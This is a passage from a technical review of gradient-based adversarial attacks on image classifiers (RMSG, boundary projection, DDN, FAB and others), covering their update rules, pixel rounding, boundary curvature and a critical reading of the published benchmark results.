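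The listing also evaluates the gradient at the image without the perturbation and never updates that image. Implemented as written, it would give the same gradient sign at every step, and the running averages would combine identical values. The intended point was presumably $x + v$. Anyone reimplementing RMSG has to decide where to evaluate the gradient, which direction to step, how to clip and what value of $\mu$ to use, so two careful implementations could easily produce different attacks.

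### The ImageNet results

Xiao and colleagues compared RMSG with I-FGSM on six ImageNet networks. With an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness levels, the white-box success rates were:

| Network | I-FGSM | RMSG |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 98.41% | 99.48% |
| Inception v4 | 96.72% | 98.99% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 96.65% | 99.24% |
| VGG16 | 94.83% | 98.51% |
| VGG19 | 92.62% | 98.43% |
| ResNet-152 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

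On VGG19, RMSG cut the failures from 7.4% to 1.6%, but the baseline looks weak. VGG19 is an undefended network, and iterated sign attacks usually bring such networks close to zero accuracy at much smaller budgets. A better step size or a few more steps might have brought the baseline's failure rate down to RMSG's.

Transfer improved in 11 of the 12 pairs of networks tested. The best-known figure is for examples made on Inception v4 and tested on Inception v3, where the rate rose from 29.36% to 36.64%. However, 36.64% also appears as the rate from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3, and the same two rows both contain 32.23%. These four cells have the four largest gains in the table, from 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points. The repeated figures could be coincidences, but a copying error seems more likely. The average gain in the other eight pairs is 0.9 points.

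It is hard to tell whether the 0.9-point difference is more than noise, because Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of images or any error bars. With 1,000 images, a success rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Under an L2 limit of 1,500, RMSG transferred better in all 12 pairs, by 0.5 to 8.7 points. For an Inception-sized image, that limit allows a root mean square change of about 2.9 brightness levels, much less than the L-infinity limit of 10. Yet both attacks transferred about twice as well between the Inception networks as they did under the L-infinity limit. The paper doesn't explain why a tighter limit on total distortion should help.

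Xiao and colleagues also emphasise that their adversarial images stay close to the originals, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.989. RMSG stops as soon as the label changes, which keeps perturbations small regardless of the divisor. They don't say whether they also let I-FGSM stop early.

The only baselines are I-FGSM, in the tables, and FGSM, in a graph. The evaluation omits MI-FGSM, the obvious comparison for an attack that uses past gradients, as well as PGD with random restarts, Carlini–Wagner and DDN. It also includes no adversarially trained networks, on which a better white-box optimiser would have had room to improve the results.

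### A follow-up that undermines the first paper

A month later, Xiao, Pun and colleagues (2019) proposed a second attack in *Adaptive Gradient Refinement for Adversarial Perturbation Generation*. It is meant to resemble AdaGrad, an older optimiser that divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. But the printed algorithm squares only the current gradient's sign and keeps no sum, so the divisor is 1, apart from the tiny constant, and the attack is the same as I-FGSM.

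It nevertheless beat I-FGSM in 11 of the 12 L-infinity transfer pairs, by up to 6.4 points. Either the code differed from the printed algorithm or the two attacks ran with different settings. If settings alone can produce a difference that large, they could also account for most of RMSG's gain.

The results for examples made on VGG19 also match RMSG's to two decimal places on all three networks tested (59.46%, 98.43% and 32.49%), which is very unlikely for two different attacks.

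The follow-up's tables do include MI-FGSM, which transferred worse than I-FGSM in nine of the 12 L-infinity pairs. Dong and colleagues had found that momentum roughly doubled transfer, and other groups later got similar results, so the follow-up's MI-FGSM was probably badly configured.

### Later adaptive attacks

Other researchers have since tried adaptive steps that keep the gradient's size. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner used, combines momentum with RMSProp's divisor. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) builds an iterative attack on Adam to improve transfer. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) also starts from Adam but replaces the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent, so pixels with weak gradients can move less.

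Despite its name, RMS-FGSM works differently from both RMSG and RMSProp. It averages the squares of the gradients, but divides the gradient's *sign* by the root of that average. Pixels with the smallest gradients therefore take the longest steps until clipping stops them, which has no obvious benefit for an attacker.

The closest thing to a fair test of RMSProp's divisor is Tao and colleagues' comparison of their AdaMI attack with a variant, AdaMI-G. Both start from MI-FGSM and replace the sign function with division by a running root mean square. AdaMI-G averages the squared gradients, as RMSProp does, while AdaMI averages the squared momentum. The table gives transfer rates from ResNet-34 to four of the seven other networks in the comparison, at a budget of 8/255. The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which estimates how much a set of altered images differs from the originals,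 so lower is better.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Swin-T | Robust EfficientNet-B0 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 22.9% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI-G | 37.8% | 21.8% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 37.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 24.6% | 28.0% | 25.1% | 34.6 |

RMSProp's own divisor raised transfer on three of the seven networks and lowered it on the other four, while changing the images more. AdaMI raised transfer on all seven, by at most about four points, but it also changed the images more than MI-FGSM did. Since transfer tends to rise with distortion, some of that gain may come from the larger perturbations. An earlier version of the idea, in *Adapting Step-size* (2023), consistently beat I-FGSM but was only "competitive" with MI-FGSM.

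These results are weak evidence about white-box strength, because all three attacks in the table fooled ResNet-34 every time. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) provides better evidence. It used Adam to attack defended networks and consistently found it stronger than sign steps. The Adam attack ran for 200 steps from 20 random starting points, and its untargeted version cut the step size tenfold after step 100 and again after step 150. The smaller steps helped most when a defence obscured the gradient. But the sign attack reported for comparison took only 20 steps, so the published results don't separate the effect of Adam from that of a longer search.

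### What the convergence proofs establish

Several of these attacks, unlike plain sign steps, have been proved to converge. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, AAAI 2024) replaces the sign with an adaptive step and adjusts the momentum automatically. It proves that the total shortfall from the best achievable loss over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per step shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for AdaMI.

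Both proofs assume that the loss is concave within the budget, meaning that it has a single hill and no separate peaks, but Mądry and colleagues had found many widely separated peaks inside such regions. Tao and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the region is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but a loss can rise in a small region without being concave. The AdaMI guarantee also applies to the average of all the images the attack visits, while the attack returns the last one. With the usual ten steps, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is still 0.32, so even a valid bound would be weak.

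The results in the AAAI paper are mixed. The new attack had a slightly lower white-box success rate than MI-FGSM on all four networks, for example 96.5% against 99.3% on ResNet-101. Among the 12 transfers between ordinary networks, it did better in six, worse in five and the same in one. It did better in all 12 transfers to adversarially trained networks, by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Long and colleagues don't cite RMSG, and their method keeps the gradient magnitudes that RMSG discards, so the good results are not evidence for RMSG's formula.

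If anything, the theory suggests that RMSG's multiplier should not grow. *The Power of Decaying Steps* attributes the instability of sign attacks to step sizes that don't shrink, and proposes letting each pixel's multiplier fall but never rise. For attacks made on ResNet-50, adding this rule to MI-FGSM raised the transfer rate to VGG16 from 59.4% to 67.2%, and to Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. RMSG's multiplier, by contrast, grows from the eighth step onwards for a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign.

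## Boundary projection, 2019: moving along the decision boundary

Boundary projection (BP), which Zhang and colleagues released in December 2019, uses only the current gradient to choose each step, whereas MI-FGSM and RMSG combine past gradients. Until the network misclassifies the image, BP follows the gradient, as other attacks do. After that, it moves mostly at right angles to the gradient to bring the image closer to the original with little effect on the network's output.

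Zhang and colleagues wanted a minimum-distortion attack fast enough for adversarial training. Boundary projection (BP) quickly crosses the decision boundary at whatever point it reaches, then uses the remaining gradient calls to move along it, whereas Carlini–Wagner and DDN keep crossing the boundary.

### Level sets and tangent planes

A level set is the set of all points at which a function has one particular value. On a map, each contour line is a level set of height. For an Inception v3 input image, which has 268,203 values, each level set of the loss is a curved surface of 268,202 dimensions.

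The gradient of the loss at any point on a level set is perpendicular to the level set. The tangent plane at that point is the plane through it perpendicular to the gradient. A short step $u$ changes the loss by about $g^{\top}u$, where $g$ is the gradient. This product is zero for any step in the tangent plane, so a short step along the plane keeps the loss nearly constant.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the level set where the difference between their scores is zero. BP uses level sets of a slightly different function, the log-probability of the true class, $\ell = \log p_y$. This is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so the attacker wants to lower $\ell$.

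### Stage 1: getting across

BP runs for a fixed number of iterations, $K$, each of which takes one gradient call. Let $x$ be the original image, $x_i$ the current one and $\hat g$ the gradient of $\ell$ at $x_i$, divided by its L2 norm. Stage 1 starts at the original image and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_i - \alpha\gamma_i\,\hat g\big), \qquad \gamma_i = \gamma_{\min} + \frac{i}{K+1}(1-\gamma_{\min})$$

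until the label changes. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma_{\min} = 0.7$, so $\gamma_i$ rises from 0.7 towards 1. With $K = 20$, the first three steps have lengths of 1.40, 1.43 and 1.46. Starting with shorter steps is meant to keep the distortion low for images near the boundary, while the later, longer ones carry distant images across.

On ImageNet, Stage 1 took three of the 20 iterations on average. Even its first step is four times as long as the average distortion of BP's final images (0.35), so most of the attack's precision has to come from Stage 2.

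### Stage 2: removing what isn't needed

Stage 2 handles misclassified images with a rule called OUT. Let $\delta = x_i - x$ be the current perturbation and $r = \delta^{\top}\hat g$ its component along the gradient. The perturbation is the sum of $r\hat g$, which points across the level set, and an orthogonal part $\delta - r\hat g$, which lies in the tangent plane. The tangent part makes the perturbation longer but does little to fool the network, so OUT shortens it and leaves $r\hat g$ unchanged.

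It aims for a new distortion of $\varepsilon = \gamma_i\|\delta\|_2$, which is always smaller than the current one. With $v = x + r\hat g$ for the point of the tangent plane closest to the original image, the step is

$$x_{i+1} = v + \frac{x_i - v}{\|x_i - v\|_2}\,\sqrt{\max(\varepsilon^2 - r^2,\ 0)}$$

By Pythagoras's theorem, the new distortion is exactly $\varepsilon$, unless the whole plane is further away than that. In that case the square root becomes zero and the image moves to $v$. (The paper's text gives the condition for this as $r \ge \varepsilon$, but $r$ is usually negative because the attack has moved against the gradient. The formula works for either sign.)

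The factor $\gamma_i$ keeps rising from where Stage 1 left it, but now a higher value means a smaller cut in distortion. If Stage 1 takes three of 20 iterations, the first OUT step is set to cut the distortion by 26%, and the last by only 3%. Seventeen unobstructed OUT steps would divide the distortion by about 15. *AttackBench* gives some support for this design, since nearly all of its top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient and none of those in first place uses a fixed step size.

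### An example in two dimensions

In a two-pixel example, the original image is at (0, 0) and the current image, which the network misclassifies, is at (−3, 4). Real pixel values can't be negative, but allowing them here keeps the arithmetic simple. The unit gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so only the first coordinate affects the loss. The perturbation has length 5 and $r = -3$, and the tangent plane is the vertical line where the first coordinate is −3.

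| γ | Target distortion | New image | New distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.00 | (−3, 2.65) | 4.00 |
| 0.85 | 3.40 | (−3, 1.60) | 3.40 |
| 0.90 | 3.06 | (−3, 0.60) | 3.06 |
| 0.95 | 2.91 | (−3, 0) | 3.00 |

In the first row, the second coordinate is $\sqrt{4^2 - 3^2} \approx 2.65$. The last target cannot be reached because every point on the line is at least 3 away from the original, so the image moves to the nearest point on the line.

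The example also shows a weakness in the method, which is that OUT stays on the level set where Stage 1 landed, even if a closer adversarial example exists. Suppose that the network misclassifies every image whose first coordinate is below −2.5, so that the closest adversarial example is about 2.5 away. If the gradient had been constant from the start, Stage 1 would have moved in a straight line along it, and the perturbation would have no tangential part for OUT to remove. BP would return the overshot image unchanged, although a few steps of bisection between that image and the original would have found the boundary.

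On a real network, the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so much of the Stage 1 perturbation ends up in the tangent plane. Stage 2 can remove much of this tangential part, as the drop to an average of 0.35 on ImageNet shows. BP therefore relies on some curvature to make progress, even though each step treats the level set as flat.

### When the image falls back

An OUT step can return the image to its correct class, because the real level set curves away from the tangent plane. The next iteration then uses a second rule, IN, which allows the distortion to grow to $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_2/\gamma_i$ and moves the image straight against the gradient until it reaches that distance from the original:

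$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \Big(r + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 - \|\delta\|_2^2 + r^2}\Big)\,\hat g$$

Suppose the image has fallen back to (−2, 1), with the same gradient and $\gamma = 0.8$. Its distortion is 2.24, so the new limit is 2.80. Since $r = -2$ and the square root is 2.61, the image moves 0.61 to the left, to (−2.61, 1).

If the boundary were at −3, the image would not yet be adversarial. A second IN step, with $\gamma = 0.85$, would move it across the boundary to (−3.13, 1).

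Zhang and colleagues introduce this rule as the solution to a different problem, finding the point at distance $\varepsilon$ from the original where the linearised loss is lowest. That point is actually $x - \varepsilon\hat g$, or (−2.80, 0) in the example. It is twice as far from the current image as (−2.61, 1), and the gradient measured at the current image may be inaccurate there, so their rule is the safer choice.

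IN may fail, so the last iteration can leave the image correctly classified. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversarial example already exists by then, because Stage 2 runs only after Stage 1 has succeeded. The attacker still has to save that example, since the printed algorithm returns the final image. DDN instead returns the closest adversarial example it found. *AttackBench* notes that many attack programs return only their last image, and guards against this by recording the best one.

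### PGD with the roles exchanged

Zhang and colleagues describe BP as the counterpart of the L2 version of PGD. PGD lowers the loss on a sphere around the original image, where the distortion is constant, while BP lowers the distortion on a level set of the loss.

PGD minimises a complicated function, but it can return to its sphere exactly by rescaling the perturbation. BP minimises a very simple function, the distance to the original, but no formula describes the surface it has to stay on. BP gets information about that surface only from one gradient at a time, so it needs the IN rule to correct the resulting errors.

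### Why rounding matters

Image files store brightness as whole numbers, but most attacks produce pixel values that fall between them. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 conference papers from 2019 and found that 88% proposed attacks whose output was not a valid digital image. Saving the output as an image rounds every value, which can undo the attack.

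The danger from rounding grows as perturbations get smaller. If an attack changes every value of an Inception v3 input image by 0.4 of a brightness level, the L2 distortion is 0.81, and rounding to the nearest level restores the original image exactly. If the change is 0.6 of a level, rounding increases the distortion from 1.22 to 2.03.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the average effect on a perturbation of length $\rho$ in a random direction. When $\rho$ is large, the rounding errors act like independent noise, and the expected squared distortion after rounding is

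$$\mathbb{E}(D^2) \approx \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12 \cdot 255^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of values. For Inception v3 the second term is 0.34, so rounding makes the perturbation longer. When $\rho$ is small, few changes reach half a level and rounding removes nearly all of them. Bonnet and colleagues use the same model and place the crossover at an L2 distortion equivalent to about 0.57 on the 0-to-1 scale. BP's average of 0.35 on ImageNet is well below that.

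BP therefore rounds the image at every iteration of Stage 2 and adjusts each step to allow for the rounding. In case OUT, it searches for the multiple of the planned step that gives the intended distortion after rounding. In case IN, it lengthens any step shorter than 0.1, since rounding would probably cancel it. Neither adjustment needs another gradient call.

The minimum of 0.1 looks too low for ImageNet. Under the same random model, a step has to be about 0.22 long before we can expect even one of the 268,203 values to change. The minimum can help only if real gradients are more concentrated on certain pixels than random directions are.

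Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of rounding on ImageNet. The success rate was 100% in every case, and the average L2 distortions were:

| Rounding | 20 gradient calls | 100 gradient calls |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| At each iteration | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| At each iteration, with corrected steps | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Rounding at each iteration helps because the next gradient is computed on a valid image, so the attack can repair any damage from rounding. Correcting the steps reduced the distortion by a further 15% with 20 calls and 12% with 100.

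The average distortion reported for rounding at the end, 1.44, is harder to accept. Without rounding, BP's average was 0.20 with 20 calls. Rounding to the nearest level can at most double the change to any pixel, so the average should be no more than 0.40, probably with many failures. The 1.44 must have another cause. It is close to 1.4, the length of the first Stage 1 step, so the program may have returned the Stage 1 image whenever rounding erased the smaller perturbation. The large gap between the first two rows depends on this figure, but the gain from correcting the steps doesn't.

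### Can rounding wait until the end?

Rounding once at the end can work if the attacker does it carefully. Carlini and Wagner round the finished image and, if this spoils the attack, try to restore it by changing one pixel value at a time.

Bonnet and colleagues developed a faster method, which chooses for each value whether to round up or down. Suppose the attack has brightened a value by 0.3 of a level. Rounding down removes the change and keeps the distortion low, while rounding up to a full level may make the error more secure. The method takes the gradient of the loss at the unrounded image and minimises

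$$\|u + q\|_2^2 + \lambda\,g^{\top}q$$

where $u$ is the perturbation, $q$ is the adjustment made by rounding, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the loss gets. Both terms are sums over the pixel values, so the attacker can settle each value separately. A search then finds the smallest $\lambda$ that leaves the image misclassified, which took at most 18 forward passes per ImageNet image.

On ResNet-18, ordinary rounding ruined the low-distortion examples from I-FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, while this method nearly preserved their success rates. BP's ablation is therefore evidence against careless rounding at the end, but it doesn't show that an attack has to round at every step. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, follows Bonnet's recommendation and uses BP with rounding as a separate final stage. Furon, one of BP's designers, worked on both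 papers.

BP's rounding accounts for saving images in files that store pixel values exactly, but not for JPEG compression, which changes the values again. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (2022) reports that the outputs of many attacks stop being adversarial when saved as ordinary image files or as JPEGs.

### How flat is the boundary?

An OUT step assumes that the level set stays close to its tangent plane for the length of the step. If the level set curves like a circle of radius $R$, a move of length $s$ along the tangent ends about $s^2/2R$ from the level set. With $R = 10$, the first move in the example above, of length 1.35, would miss by 0.09, and the last, of length 0.60, by 0.02. This is a good reason to make Stage 2's steps smaller as the attack proceeds.

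Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of two networks' decision boundaries at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundaries were nearly flat in the large majority of directions, which seems to favour BP. But they were strongly curved in a few directions, many of which were shared across images. They collected 200 of these shared directions, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and calculated how much of various perturbations lay within them.

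The part of random noise within the 200 directions had 25% of the noise's total length. For adversarial perturbations, the share was 64% on one network and 60% on the other. The boundary is therefore most curved in the directions that attacks use most. BP builds its Stage 1 perturbation from gradients at several points, so the part that OUT later removes probably lies partly in these curved directions.

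The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* likewise shows cross-sections of one network's boundary that range from flat to highly curved, depending on the plane of the cut. Bonnet and colleagues found that a linear approximation of their loss was often poor on two ordinary ResNets, though much better on an adversarially trained one. Since BP computes a new gradient at every iteration and can recover with IN, curvature is more likely to add iterations than to stop the attack.

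A second approximation is to treat the decision boundary as a level set of the true class's probability, which is inaccurate only when there are more than two classes. Suppose this probability is 0.40. The network misclassifies the image if the other two classes have 0.45 and 0.15, but classifies it correctly if they have 0.35 and 0.25. Both images lie on the same level set of BP's loss, so the attack could stay exactly on that level set and still move from an adversarial image to a correctly classified one. The logit margin from the Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this problem because it is zero exactly at the boundary.

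### Other boundary-following attacks and other norms

BP's formulas work only for the L2 norm because they rely on right angles and Pythagoras's theorem. In the example, every image from (−3, 2.65) to (−3, 0) has an L-infinity distortion of 3, so OUT's last three steps would not reduce it.

Two gradient-based attacks released in July 2019 had already moved along the decision boundary, although Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to study optimisation on it for an adversarial attack. Both earlier attacks cover several norms. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from a distant image that the network already puts in another class, such as a photograph of something else. It finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between that image and the original, in at most ten steps, and then follows the boundary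 towards the original.

Each step of the attack in "Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation" solves a small optimisation problem. It finds the point closest to the original image that lies on the linearised boundary, has valid pixel values and is within a set distance of the current point. The paper derives solutions for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. BP's OUT step is a simpler version for L2 alone, with a direct formula instead of a solver. The formula does not account for the limits on pixel values, so clipping can move the image away from the intended point.

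The other attack, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also treats the boundary as locally flat. It projects both the current image and the original onto the flat approximation and combines the two results, which pulls the search towards the original. After each success, it moves partway back towards the original in a straight line and continues from there. This step brings the image closer to the boundary, which OUT cannot do directly.

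*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes the two attacks of July 2019 as computationally heavy, because each step involves a fairly demanding optimisation problem. Its attack, FMN, adapts DDN to the same four norms. FMN uses the difference between logits as its loss, estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient until it finds an adversarial example, and then makes ever smaller changes to the permitted distortion. Like BP, which uses direct formulas, FMN avoids a solver, but it is not limited to L2.

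### The fixed step in Stage 1

Stage 2 runs only if Stage 1 changes the label. On CIFAR-10, BP fooled the network on only 97% of the images, with either 20 or 100 iterations. The cause may be the length of the steps in Stage 1. Each is at least 1.4, while a typical CIFAR-10 image lies about 0.15 from the boundary, so Stage 1 can jump over a narrow adversarial region. A shortage of iterations was probably not the cause, since 100 worked no better than 20. Nor was a missing gradient, since PGD and DDN succeeded on every image using the same normalised gradient.

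Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 4 and of $\gamma_{\min}$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The success rate stayed close to 100%, and the average distortion was mostly stable for $\gamma_{\min}$ up to 0.8. Lowering $\gamma_{\min}$ shortens the first steps of Stage 1 but also makes the first cuts in Stage 2 larger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter steps.

The $\alpha$ used in the experiments is also unclear. On ImageNet, Stage 1 reportedly took three iterations in runs of 20 but eight in runs of 100. With $\alpha = 2$, the first eight steps would be at most about 10% shorter in the longer runs, too little to explain the difference. Maho and colleagues give 0.03, citing the version Zhang and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. Anyone reimplementing BP should check the step length against the distances expected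 on the dataset.

Maho and colleagues object to any fixed value, because it will be too large for images near the boundary and too small for distant ones. They calculate $\alpha$ separately for each image, using the same linear estimate of distance as DeepFool:

$$\alpha = \frac{L(x)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_2\,\sum_{k=1}^{\kappa}\gamma_k}$$

Here $L$ is a loss that reaches zero on the boundary, and $\kappa$ is a third of the total number of iterations, rounded down. If the loss were linear, Stage 1 would reach the boundary in exactly $\kappa$ steps. For an image at an estimated distance of 0.4, with 20 iterations in total, $\kappa$ is 6 and the six values of $\gamma$ add up to 4.5, so $\alpha$ is 0.089. The steps are between 0.06 and 0.07 long instead of 1.4 or more.

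With this change, BP needed fewer gradient calls than PGD or Carlini–Wagner on an ImageNet classifier, but all three reached the same distortion given enough calls.

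## How the attacks compare in side-by-side tests

Zhang and colleagues compared boundary projection (BP) with five older attacks, using one network per dataset. The MNIST network has three convolutional layers and 99% accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network has nine convolutional layers and 92.7% accuracy. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3 and 1,000 images, 96% of which the network classified correctly. All the attacks were untargeted. Zhang and colleagues rounded the pixel values of every adversarial image to the 256 levels of an image file before measuring its L2 distortion, and they averaged the distortion only over successful attacks.

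FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD need a budget, so Zhang and colleagues ran each of them at several budgets and kept the smallest distortion that worked for each image. The table lists gradient calls for a single run, so these three attacks used several times as many as it shows.

| Attack | Gradient calls | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Success rate on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 5.80 | 5.65 | 9.18 | 88% |
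| I-FGSM | 20 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 4.90 | 100% |
| I-FGSM | 100 | 3.23 | 3.53 | 4.90 | 100% |
| PGD (L2) | 20 | 1.80 | 0.66 | 3.63 | 63% |
| PGD (L2) | 100 | 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.85 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, five constants | 100 | 1.94 | 0.56 | 1.70 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, one constant | 100 | 1.90 | 0.38 | 2.57 | 97% |
| DDN | 20 | 1.40 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 99% |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 100% |
| BP | 20 | 1.45 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 100% |
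| BP | 100 | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 100% |

On ImageNet, BP with 20 gradient calls beat every other attack with 100. With a distortion of at most 1, BP fooled the network on 96% of the images using 20 calls, while DDN fooled it on 5% using 20 calls and 97% using 100. On MNIST, BP's lead over DDN was only 3% at 100 calls. DDN's figure was slightly lower at 20 calls, but it excludes the 18% of images on which DDN failed.

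CIFAR-10 is the exception. With 100 calls, DDN needed a distortion of 0.21 and succeeded on every image, while BP needed 0.30 and succeeded on 97%. Rounding seems to cause the difference in distortion. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacks return unrounded pixel values, BP was slightly ahead, at 0.18 to DDN's 0.20. Their formula for rounding noise predicts that BP's 0.18 should rise to about 0.19 on images of this size, but it rose to 0.30, which the paper doesn't explain. The larger rise suggests that BP's corrected steps, which reduced distortion on ImageNet, increased it here.

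### Did the older attacks get a fair chance?

The BP benchmark gave Carlini–Wagner 100 gradient calls, enough for 20 steps for each of five constants. The full search in Rony and colleagues' ImageNet test used more than 21,000. Zhang and colleagues concede that their BP benchmark puts the attack "under stress", and Brendel and colleagues found that it often needs several hundred iterations. Brendel and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings for Carlini–Wagner and also tuned DDN. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they measured a median distortion of 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.24 for DDN, which reverses the order in the BP benchmark.

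DDN ran with its published default settings, which don't suit a run of 20 steps. Its radius starts at 1, grows by 5% in the first step and can then shrink by at most 5% per step, so after 20 steps it can't be below 0.40. DDN therefore could not have matched BP's average distortion of 0.20 on ImageNet without rounding, whatever directions it took. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues tuned BP's settings by trying 36 combinations on images from the training sets.

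I-FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel, so it was bound to do badly in an L2 comparison, but its large steps made its results worse. Each step was 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 20 brightness levels, while an L2 distortion of 4.90 on an Inception v3 image corresponds to only about 2.4 levels per value. When steps are so much larger than the allowed change, every pixel jumps to one of its two limits each time, and the attack can't make the fine adjustments that extra iterations are meant to allow. This would explain why 80 more steps didn't help. PGD had a similar problem on ImageNet, where its steps had length 3, about ten times the distortion of BP's final images.

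The benchmark also leaves out L-BFGS, JSMA and RMSG, but none of them is an obvious rival. L-BFGS is very slow, JSMA minimises the number of changed pixels, and RMSG is a fixed-budget attack meant mainly for the L-infinity norm. DeepFool's absence matters more, because its average distortion in Rony and colleagues' ImageNet test was about the same as that of DDN with 100 steps.

The benchmark is reasonable evidence that boundary projection finds small perturbations quickly on Inception v3, but poor evidence of which attack finds the smallest perturbation when the attacks have plenty of time. It also covers only one undefended network per dataset.

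### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on defended networks. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples, following Mądry and colleagues, and for ImageNet they used a published Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training. The average distortions with 100 gradient calls were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
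| PGD (L2) | 2.68 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Carlini–Wagner, five constants | 2.75 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| DDN | 2.12 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| BP | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The ImageNet results are a poor test of robustness because BP needed a smaller change to fool the defended Inception v3 (0.23) than the ordinary one (0.28), and so did DDN. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' own finding that ensemble training helps mainly against transferred examples. On the two networks that were harder to attack, BP and DDN differ by 6% or less.

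With 20 calls, BP succeeded on every image for all three networks, while DDN succeeded on only 43% of the MNIST images.

### Training on BP's examples

Zhang and colleagues also trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images from FGSM, DDN or BP, giving DDN and BP 20 iterations each. With FGSM, they generated new images after each pass over the training data and used them in the next pass. On CIFAR-10, they trained the FGSM network from scratch for 200 passes, but for DDN and BP they fine-tuned an already trained network for 30 passes.

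They then attacked each network with PGD, DDN and BP. The table shows the lowest average distortion among attacks that succeeded on nearly every image. The last row comes from their separate test of PGD-trained networks with the same designs.

| Training examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| FGSM | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| DDN | 2.27 | 0.68 |
| BP | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| PGD | 2.00 | 0.87 |

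Training on FGSM examples barely helped, while training on DDN or BP examples roughly tripled the distortion needed on CIFAR-10. Compared with DDN training, BP training forced the attacker to use 20% more distortion on MNIST, but only about 1% more on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues cite the 20% figure when they write that BP is in most cases a better defence than DDN.

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss how BP training compares with PGD training, which gave the most robust CIFAR-10 network of the five. On MNIST, BP training did better. They also don't report how accurate the BP-trained networks were on ordinary images, so BP training may have gained some of the extra robustness by reducing that accuracy.

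### FAB and Brendel's attack

BP's benchmark omits the two attacks most similar to BP, the boundary-following attacks of July 2019. Those attacks follow the decision boundary itself, while BP stays on the level set of the loss that it reached.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treats that boundary as a plane. Write $P(x)$ for the valid image on the plane that is closest to the original $x$, and $P(x_i)$ for the one closest to the current image. FAB moves to a weighted average of the two:

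$$x_{i+1} = (1-w)\,P(x_i) + w\,P(x), \qquad w = \min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_i + d},\ w_{\max}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d$ are the distances from the plane to the current and original images, and $w_{\max}$ is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the new image fools the network, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and repeats the procedure.

In the two-pixel example used for BP, the original was at (0, 0), the current image was at (−3, 4), and the network misclassified everything to the left of −2.5. BP kept the first coordinate at −3 and could get no closer than 3.0. FAB projects the current image and the original onto the boundary, at (−2.5, 4) and (−2.5, 0). The distances are 0.5 and 2.5, so the formula gives a weight of 0.17, which the limit cuts to 0.1, and the image moves to (−2.5, 3.6). If a point on the boundary counts as an error, the backward step takes the image to (−2.25,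 3.24), and the next projection takes it to (−2.5, 2.95). The image gradually approaches (−2.5, 0), the nearest point on the boundary. The real attack also overshoots the plane slightly at each step to make sure it crosses, and finishes with three steps of interpolation between its best result and the original.

In the same example, Brendel and colleagues' attack would take a more direct route. From (−2.5, 4) on the boundary, with steps of at most 1, it would move to (−2.5, 3), then to (−2.5, 2), and arrive two steps after that.

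Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is more computation than a BP iteration. The basic version of FAB also needs the gradient for every class, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A targeted version works with one wrong class at a time.

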